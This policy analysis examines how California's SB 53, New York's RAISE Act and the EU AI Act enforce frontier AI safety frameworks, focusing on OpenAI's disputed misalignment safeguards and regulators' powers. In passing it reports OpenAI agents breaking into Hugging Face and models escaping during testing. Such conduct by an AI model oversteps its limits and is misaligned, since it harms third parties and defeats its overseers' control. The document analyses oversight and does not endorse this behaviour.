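The argument is about a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For each level of capability, one column describes the risk and another lists the safeguards. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk column's description of models that could get around OpenAI's sandboxing or monitoring begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The framework defines this capability as carrying out a long sequence of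 actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project interprets the framework to mean that a High rating is enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI says in the system card that it intended them to apply only if the model also has long-range autonomy. It calls the existing wording "ambiguous" and promises to make the intended meaning more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

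Parts of the framework support each side. In OpenAI's favor, the safeguards column's heading describes its contents as "guidelines". Under the framework, staff are also supposed to choose safeguards by working out the ways severe harm could plausibly arise. If a model can't act alone for long, a safeguard against it escaping and attacking the company's systems may add little protection.

Two other passages support the Midas Project's position. The framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy already requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is High in any category. If the cybersecurity requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy, it would add little to that entry. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments that OpenAI can make in a safeguards report. This suggests that OpenAI should have made its argument about autonomy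 in such a report, rather than use it to argue that no report was necessary.

The Midas Project's reading therefore seems more natural, although a court might accept that the text is ambiguous. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but no court appears to have decided whether to read safety frameworks the same way.

Much of the evidence on OpenAI's conduct comes from its own card. The company monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, so the monitoring could not prevent harm. OpenAI writes that this would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The Midas Project reads this as close to admitting a gap, provided that the internal use was "large-scale". The card describes a large monitoring system covering all internal Codex use through standard software, which suggests that the use was large-scale.

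On OpenAI's reading, the outcome depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for that, so it relied on substitute measures and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and found no evidence of the capability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This weakens the claim that the model plainly couldn't run a whole attack by itself, though it doesn't prove that it could.

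OpenAI assumed its model had High capability in hacking because it could not rule this out, but it did not make the same assumption about autonomy, where its tests were weaker. The framework doesn't clearly forbid treating the two risks differently, but doing so is hard to justify as caution.

A claim that OpenAI made a false statement would be weaker. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". If the Midas Project is right about the framework, that confidence was misplaced. But OpenAI had disclosed the disputed wording, its own interpretation and the limits of its monitoring. It could argue that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, even if it lost on the duty to comply.

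The California attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI may not settle the question, because it appears to rest on other laws.

The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both a fairly specific requirement and a frank account of what it had done. If OpenAI had disclosed less about monitoring in the system card, outsiders would have had no discrepancy to cite.

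### The same company with two frameworks

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who said the model involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI would find it much harder to repeat its February defense for those models.

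Several experts also thought that the models had reached the Critical level, at which the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development". The conditions that trigger this promise are imprecise. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, critical systems. Johnston noted that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. This condition fits the July events better, but the meanings of "novel" and "hardened" are open to dispute.

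The halt also lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards and security controls, which could mean writing down a standard without meeting it. But another part of the framework requires effective safeguards while OpenAI develops a Critical model, so OpenAI would be reading its own policy selectively if it relied on the word "specified" alone.

By July, however, OpenAI had given California a different document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May, identifies itself as the framework that SB 53 requires. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

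It made sense for OpenAI to write a second document because its Preparedness Framework concerns harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the state thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The new framework refers to the lower figures and adds harmful manipulation, which the Code requires signatories to cover.

But the new document commits OpenAI to less in places where the old one was specific. Its highest cybersecurity tier copies the definition of Critical almost word for word but leaves out the duty to halt development. The document also omits the disputed requirement for misalignment safeguards. OpenAI instead commits to implementing "appropriate safety mitigations" and to not deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. It "may" ask outside experts for advice. A complaint like the one in February would have to rely on these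 general words.

California's lawyers could argue that the older document, the Preparedness Framework, still binds OpenAI. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework appears to fit that definition. The new document also describes the two as working together. OpenAI would answer that it clearly identified which document was its legal framework. If that argument succeeds, a company could remove most of the force of the duty to comply by keeping its firm promises in a voluntary policy and putting softer ones in the legal document.

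The rule on false statements partly closes this gap, because it covers any statement about managing catastrophic risk. A company that falsely announces it has followed its voluntary policy could be breaking the law, even though the policy isn't binding.

### Changing the promise

A company can also remove a promise from its framework if it no longer wants to keep it. In both California and New York, it only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and no official has to approve the change. Neither law forbids a weaker framework or specifies what counts as a good justification.

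Revising a framework doesn't excuse an earlier breach. If a company skips a required test on 1 June and deletes the requirement on 10 June, it still broke its framework on 1 June. The company also may not lie about its reasons for the revision. If it writes that new research made the test unnecessary, but its emails show that the test would have delayed a launch, the justification could be a materially false statement about how it manages risk. An honest justification such as "the test took too long" would apparently be lawful, though embarrassing.

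It can be unclear whether a company has revised its framework. In its February note, OpenAI presented its narrower reading as a clarification. If it was one, OpenAI had no modification to publish, but if the note changed the requirement, OpenAI had until about 7 March to publish a modified framework and its justification. Because this gives companies a reason to describe changes as clarifications, the state has reason to examine such descriptions closely.

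The best-known example of a company withdrawing a promise is Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages risk as its models improve. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

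Semafor, a news site, reported that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development. A serious argument for the new condition is that if one company stops while an equally capable and less careful competitor continues, the dangerous model arrives anyway, and the company that stopped has less influence over how people use it. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has similarly allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first conclude that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

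The newsletter Transformer headlined its account of Anthropic's change "The end of voluntary pauses". The main objection is that leading companies are usually close together, so a pledge to pause only with a clear lead doesn't apply when people most wanted it to. Each company can also point to the others as a reason to continue. If three developers would each stop only with a clear lead, none of them stops while the race is close, even if all three think the risk is too high.

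SB 53 probably had little to do with this revision. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law. SB 53 would have required Anthropic to justify the change only if that document contained the same pledge, and even then the company could have removed the pledge by publishing the new text and its reasons.

When Anthropic released its compliance framework in December 2025, it argued that the law would ensure companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" (Wu 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). This is accurate for a company's legal framework, but the law still allows the company to change that framework if it does so openly.

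### What the Code adds

A signatory of the Code can revise its framework too, but it must examine its own record more closely in a yearly assessment. It must do the assessment early if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to the framework, has been or will be materially undermined. A serious incident, a near miss or a major change in how the company develops models could each be a reason.

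The assessment must list failures to follow the framework and any measures the signatory needs to keep following it. If these findings indicate a risk of future failures, the signatory must write a remediation plan. The state laws require a company to review its framework every year, but not to look for its own breaches or record them.

OpenAI's legal framework promises a yearly assessment for both California and the EU, but commits to a remediation plan for failures only "[f]or the EU Code of Practice". A California official who wanted a list of those failures would have to get it another way.

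The Code also requires a signatory to keep its framework at least state of the art. Suppose a signatory deletes its promise of outside tests because they take too long. In California, the promise stops binding the company once the new framework is in force. In the EU, the AI Office could object that leading companies still use such tests, so the framework is no longer state of the art. The Code's separate rules on independent external evaluators would also still apply to the signatory.

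Article 55 of the AI Act requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risk whatever its framework contains. The framework is evidence of how the provider does this, so weakening it may make compliance harder to show. Under SB 53, a weaker framework leaves the company with less to comply with. This seems the most important difference between the regimes on this point, even though the Act's general wording doesn't specify exactly how much mitigation is enough.

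### Whether the state laws reward vague promises

Johnston told Nolan that OpenAI's alleged violation was especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, and it complies by following the plan and speaking honestly about it. Johnston was criticizing OpenAI, but the low floor is also a problem with the law, because if the state can punish a company only for breaking its own commitments, a cautious lawyer will advise it to make fewer of them.

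Suppose a company makes ten precise promises and has a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year, through oversight or bad luck. If the failures are independent, its chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

A careful developer that makes specific commitments faces more legal risk than a competitor that promises only "appropriate" measures. The competitor has almost no legal exposure for breaking its own framework, even if its models are more dangerous.

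New York's "in detail" requirement best addresses this, because a framework that promised only appropriate safeguards, without describing them, could itself break the law. A company must also comply with what it publishes, so the state can enforce many of those details. If a company writes that two outside teams test every model in its highest tier, it has to hire two teams. If it uses the same framework in California, it would be bound by that promise there too.

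Still, a detailed rule can be weak. A framework could specify which committee meets, which reports it reads and who votes, and then allow the chief executive to overrule the committee for any reason. New York would learn a great deal about the process, but the framework would not rule out any release.

Public comparison also puts some pressure on companies, since anyone can compare two frameworks and see which commits to more. But researchers were already grading frameworks in 2025 and giving low marks for risk tolerances, and vague wording remained. Comparison is also less useful if readers look at a company's ambitious voluntary policy and miss the less demanding document that binds the company.

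Breaking or dropping a commitment harms a company's reputation, but only to a limited extent. The Midas Project's complaint brought OpenAI bad publicity, and OpenAI had already promised clearer wording. But the wording it proposed was the narrower version, and its later legal framework left the requirement out. Anthropic withdrew its best-known pledge even though it had built much of its public image on safety. Concern for reputation probably deters secret breaches more than it deters changes that a company announces and defends.

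These replies weaken the objection but don't defeat it. New York could do more by using its power to make rules. DIGIT could define "in detail" to mean that a company must name the test for each threshold, the result that counts as crossing it and what the company will do then. Companies would still decide where to set the threshold, but they could no longer comply by making a promise that nobody can show they have broken.

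## What regulators can demand, test and punish

Officials who suspect that a developer has broken its framework or misled the public usually need evidence that the developer hasn't published. The European Commission can demand documents, have experts test the model and require the developer to withdraw it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain few investigative powers, so the attorneys general of California and New York rely on older, more general laws to investigate developers. For a large developer, the highest European fine is several hundred times the highest state penalty for a first violation.

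### A European case from alert to fine

A hypothetical developer with €20 billion in yearly turnover states in its Model Report that its filters stop 99% of requests for help with dangerous viruses. Its justification for releasing the model depends on that figure.

The case might start with the Scientific Panel, which can alert the AI Office under Article 90 of the AI Act if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give facts and reasons. If a panel member found a prompt that gets past the model's filters, for example, the Office would learn from the alert about a flaw that the company may have missed, but the evidence would be limited to what an outsider can learn from the public version of the model.

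Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents the Act requires the company to keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Each request must state its purpose and deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Here the AI Office would ask for every prompt and output behind the 99%, and for the grading rules. It could then redo the company's arithmetic and look for results missing from the Model Report. But the company still assembles the answer, and it can't provide results from tests it never ran.

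If the documents aren't enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Suppose the experts write 500 requests that the company's filters should block, and 60 get through. The failure rate is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 15%. If the company had claimed 1%, chance can't explain the gap. The company could reply that the experts' prompts were harder than those of real attackers, but the AI Office would have new test results that the company did not produce.

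Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the company reduce the risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that the company reduce the risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The company may offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Any new evidence at this point would concern the proposed fix, such as a test of better filters.

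The Commission's power under Article 93 comes closest of any in the three laws to an official adequacy check, because it lets a body outside the company decide that a particular model is too dangerous as it stands. But Article 93 sets no numerical threshold for a "serious" concern, so the Commission would have to defend its judgment in court without a published limit to cite.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For the developer in the example, the ceiling is

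3% × €20 billion = €600 million

Before fining the company, the Commission must let it respond to the preliminary findings and must find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The response may contain further evidence, such as emails about who approved the 99% figure. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information or access to the model.

### The AI Office's first requests

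The AI Office first requested information under Article 91 within weeks of gaining its powers. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August 2026, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, gives 24 August. One set of requests covered the security of models, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Some press accounts probably confuse the two sets when they describe more than 30 companies answering questions about safety.

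Mondaq describes the August requests as legally binding. This fits the wording of the Act better than reading them as optional, since Article 91 obliges providers of general-purpose models to supply the information and Article 101 allows fines if they don't. The requests could be mistaken for optional because, according to Mätzler, they were titled "Simple request for information", and for some AI systems that the Office supervises, a company needn't answer a "simple" request.

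cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's summary of a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures about their agents' break-ins insufficient.

On 6 November, the Office sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed afterward, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The Office could have counted the incidents itself if companies had reported all of them.

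Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies have filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The AI Office has therefore received at least some reports, but ECO doesn't specify whether any of them covered the Hugging Face break-in.

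Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape during testing. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Office has clear authority to ask how a company controls a model already on the EU market, but it would have a harder time demanding access to a model the company has never released there. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says the Commission can evaluate models before release, which may overstate what the Act allows.

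By early December 2026, there was no public record of an alert from the Scientific Panel, an evaluation under Article 92, a request to restrict a model or a fine on a developer. Virkkunen told reporters that information requests always come first and that formal investigations are possible.

The AI Office will need a lot of expertise if it tests a model itself. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support evaluations, and the Scientific Panel has 60 members, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A small team could manage five hundred prompts, but a realistic hacking test might take specialists weeks to build. The Office can hire outsiders, but some of the best-known evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, already work inside the companies it would be investigating. It may have to choose between experienced testers and testers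 with no ties to the developer.

### California's two offices

SB 53 divides oversight between two offices. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews developers' reports, but the statute doesn't authorize it to demand more documents, question employees or test a model. If a company's "short and plain statement" omits the logs, the office can ask for them, but the company can refuse.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the violation's severity and can't exceed $1 million for each one. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue must report critical safety incidents and must not lie about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no penalty for breaking either rule. To penalize the laboratory, the attorney general would need another law, such as California's unfair competition law, which treats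 a breach of other statutes as an unlawful business practice.

California's attorney general appears able to use general investigative powers to obtain a developer's underlying test data. Sections 11180 and 11181 of the state's Government Code allow the head of a state department to investigate possible violations of law and issue subpoenas before any lawsuit. A subpoena can demand testimony, physical objects, documents and other writings, which California defines to include electronic records. Test logs, transcripts, scores and graders' notes should qualify, even those from tests the company left out of its public summary.

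A company can challenge a subpoena in court. Judges generally ask whether the department has authority over the subject, whether the demand is specific enough, and whether the material is reasonably relevant. If the state suspects a published test result is false, the data behind it are plainly relevant. Lawyers' advice would normally stay private, and a court might limit who could see trade secrets.

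A subpoena obtains only existing records, so California probably couldn't use one to make a company run a new test or let officials try the model without its filters. The company may also have deleted records before the investigation began, because the only ones SB 53 requires it to keep are the passages it redacted from published documents. The AI Office could respond to missing data by testing the model itself, but SB 53 doesn't give California that power.

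Bonta used this power when he subpoenaed OpenAI. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that his office had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes questions about cybersecurity incidents and risks but doesn't list the records demanded. It mentions new state laws on chatbots and toys, but not SB 53. In CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company looked forward to providing information.

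It isn't clear how much of the information in Bonta's November lawsuit came from the subpoena. Bonta has also said that his team is looking "very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

There is no public record of a penalty under SB 53, or of state action over the alleged breach involving GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 doesn't establish a technical team at either office, so the attorney general may need to hire experts to interpret the test data he obtains.

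### New York's new regulator

New York has a specialized regulator, DIGIT, with its own income. Large developers must renew their disclosure statements with it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other important information changes.

If a company doesn't register or gives false information, DIGIT can give notice, hold a hearing and impose a penalty of $1,000 a day without going to court. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, or about ten minutes of revenue for a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover. The attorney general could probably seek a larger penalty as well, because the statement is a document that the law requires.

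Developers also pay for DIGIT's work through assessments in "pro rata shares", but the statute doesn't specify how to calculate a share. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budget contains $10.4 million for the law. If DIGIT recovered all of it equally from eight developers, each would pay $1.3 million, which is more than the maximum penalty for a first violation. These assessments should make DIGIT less dependent on the legislature for money, but they also give developers a reason to lobby for a small office.

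Summaries of risk from internal use are due 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter under current guidance from the Department of Financial Services, the National Law Review reports. The first summary covering a full quarter under the law should therefore arrive by the end of April 2027.

DIGIT could get much more information by making rules. Section 1429 of the New York State Senate's text allows it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that serve safety and transparency, such as information after a critical safety incident and the transmission of frameworks. DIGIT could require a company to follow its brief first report with a full analysis of what went wrong, as the Code already does. These are only examples, so a rule could also cover test results.

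DIGIT has a good argument for demanding test data, since the statute's findings call for "objective disclosures" and a summary without data is hard to describe as objective. A developer might respond that the legislature wanted disclosure, not a regulator reading its internal test records, but that argument is weaker. However, section 1429 concerns information and doesn't mention access to models, so a rule that made companies submit to official tests would be much easier to challenge in court.

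DIGIT could also add questions to the disclosure statement, such as how many models the developer has above the compute threshold.

DIGIT does not appear to have published any draft rules as of early December 2026. New York normally allows at least 60 days for comment on a proposed rule, so DIGIT could not have an ordinary rule in force when the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It might adopt an emergency rule, but would have to justify the urgency.

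The attorney general handles the larger penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, these apply only to large developers. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Her office also has a general power to subpoena evidence of repeated or persistent illegal conduct in business, and in a serious case that power would probably cover test data.

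WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that DIGIT's first full-time employee is Marc Gilman and that more are due to join. Gilman was previously general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, a compliance technology company. The state has not announced the office's final size, according to Finance.ua. Lawyers and financial regulators can check filings and compare promises with conduct, but judging a biological test takes other skills.

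Some of those skills may come from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital. According to The Paypers, the center will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review frameworks. The RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give the center special access, so unless companies agree to provide it, the center may have to test the same filtered versions as everyone else.

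*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Since DIGIT is already allowed to share such reports with other government bodies, California could learn about an incident from New York within days, before its own 15-day deadline passes.

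### What a violation costs

The three laws compare as follows for the developer with €20 billion in turnover. The percentages treat one dollar as equal to one euro, which is close enough here.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest penalty, first violation | €600 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Highest penalty, later violation | €600 million | $1 million | $3 million |
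| First penalty as share of turnover | 3% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| Who imposes it | Commission, subject to court review | Court, if the attorney general sues | Court, if the attorney general sues |
| Express power to have a model withdrawn | Yes | No | No |

The company takes in €1 million in less than half an hour. Suppose it could make €10 million in extra profit by skipping a test that its framework requires and launching a model a week early. Even if it were certain to pay a California penalty of $1 million, it would be about €9 million better off. In the EU, skipping the test would lose money on average if the chance of receiving the maximum fine of €600 million were more than about 1.7% (10 ÷ 600).

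The €600 million is a maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate, so its first fine under these rules could be far lower.

The state caps apply to each violation, so the total can exceed $1 million. If the company skipped the promised test for five models, the attorney general could claim five violations, with penalties of up to $5 million in California. In New York, the maximum would be $13 million, made up of $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other four. The company might argue that a violation is "subsequent" only after a court has ruled on an earlier one. That reading would lower the New York maximum to $5 million. It would take about 600 violations in California, or about 200 in New York, for penalties to reach €600 million.

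Neither statute defines what counts as one violation. A prosecutor could try to count each day a company failed to follow its framework as a separate violation. But New York's legislature wrote a daily penalty for failing to register and none for failing to follow a framework, so a court would probably infer that the legislature did not intend one there.

A proposed New York bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would set fines of up to $1 million per day for a first violation and $3 million per day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. A repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost up to $90 million. The bill would also require annual outside audits and make a senior officer certify the company's filings. It would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, including well-funded laboratories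 that don't yet have much revenue.

California's $1 million cap on penalties applies even when a company deliberately conceals a fatal incident, and it seems much too low to change a large company's decisions in such a case. Low penalties are more defensible for a late form or a missing section in a report. The fine is also not the only deterrent, since a finding that a company lied about catastrophic risk would hurt its standing with customers and investors.

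This may help explain why California's case against OpenAI appears to rest on older laws. The unfair competition law allows penalties of only $2,500 per violation, but courts can sometimes count violations by the number of people affected. They can also order a company to change its conduct. Florida's attorney general has gone further and asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides for such an order.

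### Federal investigations and preemption

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is also collecting evidence. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By early November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company. The states have no automatic right to see the evidence it collects.

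The federal government has tried to override state AI laws, a step known as preemption. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta counts three federal attempts to prevent state regulation and says he opposed all of them.

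None of these attempts had displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. A president can't repeal a state statute by executive order. Displacing one requires an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation that conflicts with the state law, or a court ruling that the state law is unconstitutional. No such act, regulation or ruling against either law appears to be on record.

A future federal law could replace only the states' duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, and leave their general consumer laws alone. California could then still bring a case like the one against OpenAI, but without the public documents that help outsiders find grounds for complaint. A broader law could remove both those duties and the state's power to bring such cases.

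AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) shows that California anticipated some of this. The act doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true even without the clause. It also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body, and this exception does narrow the act. For example, if a defense contract forbade a company to reveal that a certain model existed, the company would not have to publish a transparency report about it.

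An equivalent federal rule can replace a state's incident reporting only if California's Office of Emergency Services or New York's DIGIT designates it. The rule can be a law, regulation or guidance document, but it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard instead. If it doesn't follow that standard, it violates state law, so a state attorney general could seek penalties from a large developer for ignoring federal guidance, even if no federal agency had enforced it.

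Infobae reports that a presidential task force, co-chaired by FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. The order is a possible candidate for designation. It requires faster reporting than either state does, but the states would also have to check that it covers the same incidents, counts as a law, regulation or guidance document, and is aimed at catastrophic risk. Neither state appears to have designated this order or any other federal rule, so developers still have to report to California and, from January, to New York.
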